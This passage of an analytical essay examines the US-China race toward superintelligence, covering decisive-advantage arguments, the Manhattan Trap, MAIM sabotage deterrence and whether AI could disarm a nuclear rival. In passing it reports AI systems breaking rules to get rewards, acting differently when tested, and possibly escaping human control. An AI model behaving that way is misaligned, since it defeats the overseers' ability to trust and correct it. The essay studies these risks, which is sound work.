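2. A country that controls such AI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
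3. A country's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gets that advantage, so a rival's victory would be much worse than its own.
4. The rival is racing or is likely to start.

The argument loses its urgency without the first premise. A country that expected AGI in fifty years could negotiate, strengthen its defences or wait to see what its rivals did. Cooperation is also easier to sustain in RAND's repeated game when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round.

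If the second premise is false, powerful AI may still bring wealth and better weapons, but no country wins the contest outright. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare it to economic growth, where no one wins a "GDP race". Countries that fell behind could combine against the leader and might eventually catch up. In the RAND model, this would shrink the prize gap by raising the value of arriving second. Governments would still compete, but falling behind would no longer threaten their independence.

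The third premise fails if the rival's victory would be tolerable. A close American ally, for example, may not need to beat the United States to AGI if it expects a dominant United States to respect its freedoms. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that its victory would be better for the world. An American can defend the second claim by arguing that democracies would use their power more responsibly, though China's leaders are unlikely to agree. The first claim requires only that a rival with a decisive advantage would be a grave threat, and China's leaders could readily believe that about the United States.

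Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that if the fourth premise is false, and other countries aren't planning to build AGI rapidly, there is no urgent need to race. But the payoffs they use to illustrate the case for racing form a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country would race even if its rival did not. Learning that the rival had stopped would lead to restraint only in a trust dilemma. Aschenbrenner's version of the premise was a forecast that the Chinese government would make an all-out effort once the commercial success of AI made its importance obvious.

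A country could accept all four premises and still decide not to race if racing made it likely to lose control of its own AI. Advocates of racing have three further arguments, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Well-controlled AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delay would postpone those benefits. Safety research may need more capable systems, both to study and to do some of the work, in which case slowing down would improve safety less than one might expect. And if an intelligence explosion is possible, AGI and the advantage it brings may be close. Amodei used to find the second argument persuasive. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models are informative enough for researchers to make good use of the extra time.

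### Four capabilities that might make the lead decisive

Advocates of an American lead expect it to become decisive through some combination of military and cyber offence, strategic defence, explosive growth and control of information. Offence could work fastest. Aschenbrenner suggests the first superintelligent systems might be able to shut down an adversary's military by hacking it, before anyone had used them to design new weapons or run factories. Drone swarms and other new weapons would take longer because a country would have to build them.

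Strategic defence would protect the leading state from retaliation. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories building thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which Israel, the United States and their allies reportedly intercepted 99 per cent of about 300 missiles. But the remaining one per cent would be three missiles, which could each destroy a city if they carried nuclear warheads.

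A state could weaken a rival without a battle by controlling information. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei warned that autocracies could use AI for mass surveillance, propaganda tailored to each person over many years, and strategic advice from a "virtual Bismarck". According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he opposes democracies using mass surveillance and propaganda against their own people but finds it acceptable to use the same tools against autocratic adversaries. He also wants democracies' intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". A Chinese official who read this would have reason to see an American lead as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, even if the United States never planned an attack.

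### Outgrowing a rival

Explosive growth could give a country a decisive advantage without any hostile act. Aschenbrenner thinks that once AI and robots can do all the work, growth could reach tens of per cent a year. If two economies started at the same size and one grew by 30 per cent a year while the other grew by 5 per cent, the first would be more than eight times as large as the second after ten years.

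| Year | Faster economy | Slower economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 220 | 116 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 371 | 128 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 1,379 | 163 | 8.5 |

The ratio grows by a factor of 1.30/1.05, or about 1.24, each year, so it doubles roughly every 3.2 years. After a decade the slower country is 63 per cent richer than when it started, but far less powerful relative to the faster country. If the faster country then spent 3 per cent of its output on its military, the slower one would have to spend about 25 per cent to match it. The result depends on how long the difference in growth lasts. If the slower country copied the technology after five years and began to grow by 30 per cent too, the ratio would stay at 2.9.

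Outgrowing the rest of the world is harder than outgrowing one rival. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If its economy grew by 30 per cent a year and the rest of the world's by 5 per cent, it would produce half of world output after about five years and 74 per cent after ten, but would take about 27 years to reach 99 per cent.

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, describes a faster route in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a larger economy doesn't necessarily grow faster than a smaller one. But if AI could do both mental and physical work, a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output and then more workers. Growth would accelerate, and the larger economy would accelerate first. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

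*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's initial output, *t* is time and *k* sets how strongly its growth depends on its size. Suppose one country starts with an output of 2 and grows by 4 per cent a year, while another starts with 1 and grows by 2 per cent. After 20 years the equation gives them 10 and 1.67, so a ratio of two to one has become six to one. After 24 years it is 26 to one. The equation makes the larger economy infinite in year 25, so it can't describe growth indefinitely, but it shows how a modest initial lead could become overwhelming. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

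Trade raises the share of world output that a country needs in order to dominate. If the United States tried to grow on its own with a quarter of world output, the countries producing the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by leading in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a comparable rise would take the American share to about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

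Davidson thinks copying is a more serious obstacle, because countries behind the frontier can adopt technologies that the leader had to discover. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so American AI companies would make the most money by selling their services abroad, and foreign factories would make many of the new machines. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks this would be easier than Davidson expects, because AI systems would replace the people who might leak secrets to foreign spies. The commenter argues that even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a sizeable head start in an intelligence explosion and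 other countries neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo.

Those conditions matter for the security dilemma because Davidson deliberately leaves out military intervention. A country that outgrew its rivals peacefully would break no international rule and might not mean any harm. Its rivals would still face the prospect of permanent weakness, and they could not deter it by threatening retaliation, because there would be no attack to retaliate against.

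### Why coming second frightens states that want only safety

For a government that wants only safety, the greatest danger is holding back while a rival gains a decisive advantage, because it may never recover. It can fear this without being certain of the rival's intentions. Aschenbrenner admits he is unsure of China's intentions, but he also writes that anyone with the power of superintelligence will find it hard to resist using it. He offers this as a reason for the United States to win, but a Chinese planner could take it as a reason for China to win.

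### What it means to lead in AI

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never says what a Chinese lead would consist of. One country could have the best models while the other had more robots, better factories or stronger cyber defences. An American company might release the best model in September and a Chinese company a better one in October. Building an army of drones also takes minerals, components, factories, energy and trained units, none of which follow from a higher test score. Bauschard would ask whether an advantage works reliably outside tests, can overcome the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and will last beyond the next release.

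Aschenbrenner has a better answer to this than Amodei. He argues that the lead that matters is in reaching superintelligence, because a country that automated research and industry first could use them to get ahead in everything else. But getting ahead would take longer in some capabilities than in others. Suppose a country is nine months ahead, and needs three months to turn a new model into a cyber weapon but three years to build a fleet of drones. If its rival worked at the same speed, the first country would be the only one with the cyber weapon for nine months. The lead might matter much less in a drone war, because the rival would have an equally good model more than two years before the first country's fleet was ready. It could use that time to prepare defences or, if it had better factories, to build its own drones faster. Anyone who claims that a lead would be decisive therefore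 needs to say which capability they mean, and compare the length of the lead with the time needed to build it.

Amodei's company, Anthropic, has drawn similar criticism. It argued in a May 2026 paper that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI, and contrasted a commanding American lead in 2028 with a close race that ends in authoritarian leadership. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's confidence in such claims to religious faith. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because it competes with Chinese developers that offer similar models at lower prices. That interest doesn't make its argument wrong, but it is a reason to ask for evidence that a lead in models would bring military dominance.

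The missing definition also affects how a rival would interpret American policy. Bauschard wants democracies to have enough AI to deter aggression and defend themselves. A government could at least try to define "enough", for instance as the ability to stop a particular kind of cyberattack. But a lead "as large as possible" has no upper limit, so China's leaders would find it hard to tell whether a government pursuing one wanted safety or dominance.

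## The case that a decisive prize makes racing self-defeating

Some opponents of an AI race accept, at least for the sake of argument, Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could let one country dominate all the others, but they see this as a reason not to race. If superintelligence is that powerful, rivals may go to war to stop anyone from building it, and whoever does build it will have a system strong enough to overpower them.

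### Three dangers on the way to winning

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) borrow two assumptions from advocates of an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They don't defend either assumption, but argue that a government that believes both should expect a race to go badly, because it would have to avoid a war, keep control of its AI and then survive the consequences of winning.

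The danger of war arises before anyone has superintelligence. China has reason to stop a US project that could cancel its nuclear deterrent before the project succeeds, because if China could still deter the United States afterwards, the advantage wouldn't be decisive. Katzke and Futerman expect a limited attack, since an all-out one would be suicidal. China might use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even a tactical nuclear weapon against data centres and chip factories, and hope that Washington would not escalate. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly turned to direct military conflict, though players in a game risk much less than real leaders do.

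China could also try to steal the technology, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. If spying works, the United States loses its lead. If American security is good enough to prevent spying, force becomes China's main remaining option. Moving the work to a few heavily guarded sites would also make it easier to destroy in one attack.

Katzke and Futerman can think of only three ways to race without running this risk:

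- China might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it wouldn't be racing, and the United States would have no need to hurry.
- The United States might hide its progress. This would be difficult, because a rival could watch its construction sites, electricity use, chip supplies and researchers.
- China might hold its fire because it expected to win. That would require a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

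The next danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat every other country's military could presumably defeat its owner's as well, so the power that makes it worth racing for would also make losing control of it as bad as an accident could be. Katzke and Futerman argue that such an accident is more likely if the advantage is decisive, because AI would have to improve very quickly to provide one, but they take no position on how likely it is overall.

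A project that got past both dangers would give enormous power to the people who ran it, perhaps one company or one part of the national security establishment. They would be well placed to stage a coup, and the race would have given them reason to work in secret, without public debate. This is a serious problem for Americans who want to win in order to protect liberal democracy. It may trouble China's leaders less, since China is not a liberal democracy, but they would still have to worry about which of them controlled the system.

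Rendall and colleagues also describe a triple risk of losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They think American talk of a race could provoke China into joining one, and Washington would then have created the competitor it feared. A war could also start without a deliberate attack on an AI project. Governments with little time to decide might hand nuclear decisions to AI, and a country could enter a crisis without knowing that a secret cyberattack had compromised its forces. A race could also make the dispute over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

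On loss of control, Rendall and colleagues point out that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get rewards, and that some behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. A race would leave less time to solve these problems and make countries less willing to work on them together. It would also let the least cautious developer decide how much risk everyone faces.

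### Whether a decisive lead requires dangerous speed

The link between a decisive advantage and loss of control depends on how fast AI progresses. Katzke and Futerman give two reasons why gradual progress is unlikely to produce such an advantage. Rivals would see who was winning and could intervene early, and the technology would spread across borders before the leader was far enough ahead.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, because gradual progress gives rivals more time to act but no obvious moment to do so. A government that would bomb a data centre to stop an intelligence explosion might not bomb one because the other country's economy had grown by 12 per cent instead of 10. The second reason is stronger, since even Davidson, who thinks one country could outgrow the rest of the world, expects it would need a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

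The speed needed to gain a decisive advantage also depends on the size of the lead. By Bostrom's reasoning, a country with a three-month lead would have to get from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence in less than three months. A country with a two-year lead could take 18 months, which would give it much more time to test each generation of systems. Gaining a decisive advantage is therefore most likely to require dangerous speed when the race is close.

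A large lead increases the danger of war, so Aschenbrenner's plan to build one and use part of it to work on safety is riskier than the preceding argument makes it seem. The further China fell behind, the less hope it would have of catching up and the more reason it would have to attack. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without a fight. The United States would then have to intimidate China into accepting its rules, or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that wants to use its lead for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration does.

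One can also oppose racing without believing in a decisive prize. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that countries gain little by giving up safety rules for speed because leads in AI disappear within months. His argument is compatible with Katzke and Futerman's, because they assume a decisive prize only to show what follows from it.

### How much trust a rational state would need

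Katzke and Futerman argue that if a race is this dangerous, the United States and China face a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026) reaches a compatible result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root adds cumulative dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

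In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same, and even poor inspections could give it that much confidence.

But 0 is a mild penalty for ending up at the mercy of a hostile superpower. If it were −100, a state would need to be about 93 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman are right that a more dangerous race makes restraint easier to justify. However, a more decisive prize makes misplaced trust more harmful, and they don't show which effect is larger.

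They give another example in which a rational state does not hold back. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States stops, and it considers that outcome equally bad whether or not China keeps control. The United States therefore goes ahead. It would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China wouldn't build superintelligence.

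Adding the danger of war could reverse that decision. Suppose that going ahead also carries a 15 per cent chance of a disastrous war. The United States would then have an 85 per cent chance of avoiding war and, if it did, a 90 per cent chance of keeping control. Its chance of doing both would be 76.5 per cent, leaving a 23.5 per cent chance of disaster. Stopping would be the better choice, because it carries a 20 per cent chance of disaster. For a state in this position, the case against racing depends heavily on how likely a preventive attack is.

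Katzke and Futerman accept that inspectors would struggle to police AI in general because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate. They think superintelligence would be easier to control because no country's economy would depend on it yet and building it would require the largest data centres, which satellites can see. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further evidence.

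That distinction is now harder to draw because, as Amodei describes, AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. An inspector would have to distinguish a project to build superintelligence from a company improving its products. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would also become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence with widely accessible hardware.

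### Sabotage as a deterrent

Governments that can't trust each other's promises might rely on threats instead. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed this with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They called their plan Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the plan against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

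The argument starts from the same fear as *The Manhattan Trap*. Rivals would not trust a country with sole control of superintelligence to use it peacefully, so they would rather sabotage its project than let it succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage would be feasible because the most advanced data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, most AI companies have poor security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A government that expected sabotage would have reason to give up its bid for sole control and accept slower development that other countries could monitor.

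They mainly want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. States would say in advance what they would not tolerate, start with minor disruption and escalate if the other side continued. The threat applies to whoever is ahead. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* asks how the United States might reasonably respond if Beijing were ahead and about to reach this stage. Hendrycks and Khoja hope sabotage would delay the most destabilising projects for some years, until states could agree on inspections.

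### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, object that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail. A state that stops its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme, which is roughly what it would lose to sabotage. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis also doubts that a determined racer would lose enough from an attack to be deterred.

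The less reliable sabotage is, the more harm it has to do to deter a state from racing. Suppose that achieving dominance is worth 100 more to a state than stopping, and that sabotage works nine times out of ten. Racing still has an expected gain of 10 unless sabotage does damage beyond ending the bid. To deter the state, that extra damage would have to exceed about 11. If sabotage worked only half the time, the damage would have to exceed 100. But a more harmful attack is more likely to provoke retaliation.

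Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods of development. If it also refused to negotiate, other countries would know that its intentions were hostile.

Rivals would find it hard, however, to infer intentions from protection alone. A company guarding its models against thieves may look much like one preparing a bid for dominance. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller lists protection as one of three ways to avert attacks on AI projects, alongside threats of retaliation and reassurance. Under MAIM, a well-protected project is alarming because rivals can no longer stop it. This recreates the security dilemma, much as a missile shield over cities does under nuclear deterrence.

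In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney find that mutual sabotage lacks most of the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|---|
| A clear red line | A nuclear attack is unmistakable. | AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly calls for a response. |
| Visible threats | States can see missiles coming. | States may hide projects or misjudge what a rival's AI can do. |
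| A known attacker | The victim knows whom to punish. | AI could imitate another country's methods. |
| Surviving forces | Enough weapons survive to retaliate. | Nobody knows what advanced AI could disable. |
| A reliable response | The attacker can't stop the retaliation. | The victim can rebuild data centres or move its work. |
| Control of the weapon | Warheads don't launch themselves. | AI systems might escape human control. |
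| Shared understanding | Both sides know the consequences. | Governments have not yet accepted these rules. |

Hendrycks and Khoja consider much of this comparison irrelevant. MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't require forces that can retaliate afterwards. They also say that fear of sabotage can deter a state even if the state would never learn who was responsible. But they want early sabotage to act as a warning, which is difficult if the victim can't tell who sent it.

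They have a better answer on red lines. American generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be. No rival has tested that threshold. But Wildeford and Delaney cite a similar American threat from 2018 as a reason for China not to sabotage an American AI project. If ambiguous threats work, they can protect data centres as well as power grids.

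Timing is a harder problem. Abecassis argues that an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. Even then, states would have to know how far a rival had progressed. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing this reliably is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. MAIM depends on an intelligence explosion being fast enough to give the leader a decisive advantage but slow enough for others to notice and interrupt, and nobody knows whether one would be.

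Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state with poor intelligence might attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja agree, but they attribute the danger to superintelligence races in general and say clearer threats and better communication would reduce it. Other proposals rely less on threats. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of the race. A country that could survive its rival's progress would have less reason to attack.

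### How likely a preventive attack is

Burdette and Demelash's 2025 RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, examines what might lead a state to attack a rival's AGI programme. Leaders' beliefs matter a great deal. According to the newsletter Import AI, this research presents AI experts with an awkward choice. They could tell governments how powerful AI might become, which would help governments prepare but could also make an attack more likely, or they could say little and hope that the technology turns out to be stabilising.

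Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that an attack would happen. Superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, so leaders are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not destroy a programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that appears harmless. Wildeford and Delaney agree that governments currently regard training AI as normal and missile strikes on data centres as unthinkable.

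But the United States did accept a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think a government might accept one again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if it could see that the rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion.

A hypothetical example shows why that evidence would matter. Suppose a Chinese leader considers American domination and nuclear war equally bad, and thinks an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping an American project. If the leader sees a 20 per cent chance that the project will lead to domination, an attack would reduce that danger by 10 percentage points, so it would be worthwhile only if it carried less than a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war. If an intelligence explosion raised the leader's estimate to 90 per cent, an attack would reduce the danger by 45 points, and any risk of nuclear war below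 45 per cent would seem acceptable.

This also exposes a gap in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman treat states as either knowing about the decisive prize, which makes them willing both to race and to attack, or not knowing about it, in which case they are likely to do neither. But a leader who saw a 20 per cent chance of American domination might spend heavily on AI without considering an attack. States with moderate beliefs could therefore race for years under little threat of war. The danger would rise sharply if they became convinced that the prize was real and that their rival was about to take it, and by then each side would have built much of what the other feared.

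A preventive attack thus looks unlikely now but much more plausible late in a close or visibly lopsided race, so its low probability today is weak evidence that a state could finish a race safely.

### The price of holding back alone

Advocates of racing can accept all these dangers and still oppose stopping. They argue that a country that holds back without knowing that its rival has done the same could give the rival the prize and still face the danger of an uncontrolled AI. Katzke and Futerman make the same point with the example of a state that goes ahead despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control.

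Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might reject MAIM. It could threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage, protect its data centres and make its progress hard for China to judge. They call this risky but not obviously riskier than a system of sabotage without agreed red lines, and it would keep an American victory possible. Accepting limits would preserve the current balance of power and give up a chance to make the world more liberal and democratic. A Chinese planner would see a possible American victory as a threat, and American secrecy would make it harder to tell how close that victory was.

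Katzke and Futerman reply that inspections don't have to be perfect, because a state that cheated would gain little if its rival noticed and resumed the race. This is convincing if the rival can catch up in time. If inspectors would discover cheating within two months and the cheater needed a year to reach superintelligence, the rival would have at least ten months to respond. If the cheater needed only six weeks, it could finish before anyone noticed.

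Countries can take some steps without trusting each other. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to share research on keeping AI under control, just as it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Neither country benefits if the other loses control of a superintelligence, so the United States would have reason to share this research even if China were racing. Sharing it would not remove the motive to race, however. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also found that making a dangerous technology safer can tempt competitors to use it sooner.

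## The case that a nuclear-armed rival could not be disarmed

Aschenbrenner's plan and *The Manhattan Trap* both start from the idea that superintelligence could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent. *Superintelligence Strategy* raises the possibility of a "transparent" ocean in which submarines could no longer hide. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could reliably disarm a nuclear power. He argues in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, that even a country with superintelligence could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival and would have limited power to coerce it over anything vital. On this view, a nuclear power that came second would keep its independence, so the prize gap would be much smaller than advocates of racing suppose.

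### What nuclear weapons changed

Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, not because of their sheer force. A country that is losing on the battlefield can still do terrible harm to the winner, and the winner knows this before the war begins.

North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and about 7 per cent as many as the United States, and its economy is tiny. Before 1945, a country that weak would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its nuclear forces now make it fairly secure against invasion, even without an ally. The United States has thousands more warheads, but they have not made it easier to overthrow Kim Jong Un or to stop him building more weapons.

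Fearon compares war between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about winning. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction. Each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, or in the extreme by using a few nuclear weapons, and the side that cares more may outbid the side with the better army. Kim probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. The auction can still end in disaster, especially when both sides care intensely, as they might over Taiwan.

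This also limits what a country could gain by outgrowing its rivals. A country whose economy grew by 30 per cent a year could pay for a powerful army, but it still couldn't march on a nuclear power's capital without putting its own cities at risk. Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has little leverage over Moscow on the issues Russia cares about most.

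Fearon argues that a country could escape this situation only with AI that gave it either a disarming first strike or a near-perfect defence. He makes an exception for AI that could control people's minds, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most serious problems.

### Destroying every weapon at once

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and missile silos at nearly the same time. Submarines are usually the hardest to find. Winter-Levy writes that the search would cover tens of millions of square miles of water, which blocks radar and distorts sound, and that the submarines are so quiet they sometimes collide with one another. AI could help by combining faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Even one submarine that escaped could carry as many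 as 200 warheads. Winter-Levy cites an estimate by the researcher Tom Stefanick that missile submarines will remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years.

AI has better prospects of finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives developers pictures to train an AI system on. If AI narrowed down where the launchers might be, an attacker would need fewer warheads to cover the area. But the defender can respond cheaply. In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, mentioned netting over roads and decoy vehicles, neither of which requires the defender to have equally good AI.

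The attacker must destroy every launcher, so it needs to be extraordinarily reliable against each one. If it has the same independent chance, *q*, of destroying each of *n* launchers, its chance of destroying them all is *qⁿ*. The results below use illustrative numbers.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | 20 launchers | 100 launchers | 300 launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% | Below 0.1% |
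| 99% | 82% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 74% |

In a real attack, the results of individual strikes would be linked, since one mistake about a type of decoy could spare many launchers. For a given average success rate, this would make complete success more likely than the table shows, but it would also make a failure much worse.

Fearon thinks the attacker's deeper problem is that it could not know which row of the table described its situation. Destroying another country's nuclear forces would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody can rehearse, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system by running it every day and fixing what goes wrong. AI might produce better simulations, but they would rest on assumptions about hidden forces, and planners would have no good way to tell whether the simulations had improved. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an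 AI system had found all of China's weapons would believe it and risk American cities by acting on it.

A first strike depends on sensor fusion, which combines incomplete and conflicting readings into one picture of where everything is. In his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, RAND researcher Edward Geist makes the stronger claim that this problem may be computationally intractable. He argues from theoretical computer science that the number of calculations may grow so quickly that no computer, however advanced, could finish them in a useful time. The defender could also make the problem harder by adding decoys and using AI to improve its deceptions.

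Fearon largely agrees with Geist, but Winter-Levy is less sure. Computers often find good approximate answers to problems they can't solve exactly, so intractability alone would not prevent AI from locating most of a rival's forces. Showing that it had found all of them would be harder, and an attacker needs that assurance before firing.

A state that lost confidence in its hiding places could also find new ones. Fearon reports a colleague's suggestion that if the oceans became transparent, the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy navies could not reach them.

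### Stopping every missile

A missile shield would need to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and destroy them all within about half an hour. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years, and that even this might stop only an arsenal the size of North Korea's and would not stop Russia's.

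AI could predict missile paths faster, help tell warheads from decoys, and perhaps design cheaper interceptors. But the attacker can respond to whatever the defender builds. Some newer missiles can change course in flight, and Fearon points out that no intelligence can predict a turn the attacker chose at random. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors, so an attacker can add false targets faster than the defender can afford to shoot them down. The defender also needs accurate data on decoys to train its AI, and rivals can stage their missile tests to produce misleading data.

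Even a perfect missile shield would stop only missiles. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, partly because it worried about American missile defences. Fearon thinks that a nuclear power facing a much better shield would look for other ways to deliver its weapons, including smuggling. This would preserve the threat of retaliation, but the new weapons might be harder to control than missiles in silos and more likely to cause an accident.

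### Cutting off the order to retaliate

A cyberattack might leave the weapons intact but prevent leaders from using them. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way AI might help an attacker cripple a rival's command system, and the hardest to assess. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that technological change has already made nuclear forces easier to attack, particularly the systems that carry warnings and orders.

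Fearon's main answer is that a state can isolate its nuclear systems. They are already significantly separated from outside networks, and a state that feared AI could separate them further. Some orders must still travel by radio, but he would be surprised if strong encryption and printed code tables could not protect them. This is his least developed argument. He offers only an expectation about security engineering, and AI is quickly getting better at finding flaws in software.

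He has a better argument about what would happen after a successful cyberattack. The victim could restore its communications, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government first. Malicious software that damaged the weapons themselves could disable them for longer, though probably not permanently. A cyberattack is therefore most useful for giving the attacker time for a physical attack, which would still require finding every submarine and launcher.

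States have also prepared to retaliate without new orders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if a nuclear attack appears to have destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if the country's leaders appeared to have been killed. The attacker could not be sure of overcoming such arrangements, because testing its software on the real network would look like the start of a nuclear war.

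### The case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy

Some scholars thought that deterrence was eroding before worries about superintelligence became widespread. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that states have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hardening or hiding them, but that more accurate missiles have weakened the first method and better sensors are weakening the second. They conclude that deterrence is "neither automatic nor permanent", and that the United States should improve its ability to strike enemy nuclear forces. Their argument would help explain why nuclear powers still compete so intensely for security, since much of that competition would be pointless if every arsenal were permanently safe.

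Winter-Levy notes that the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviets were slow to adapt. A leading country can therefore gain a real advantage for years, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the whole Soviet arsenal.

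Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, applies this concern to AI. He argues that disarming a rival has always been physically possible but far too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the country building missiles wins the contest. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI might then afford vast networks of satellites, underwater drones and interceptors, while a rival still paying the old prices could not afford the countermeasures needed to keep up.

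This is a relevant challenge to Fearon, because decoys and extra launchers protect a state only if it can afford enough of them. But the argument depends on very large savings. In Pimpale's example, the price of an interceptor falls a hundredfold, to $100,000. If it fell only tenfold, an interceptor would cost as much as the missile, and decoys would still be cheaper.

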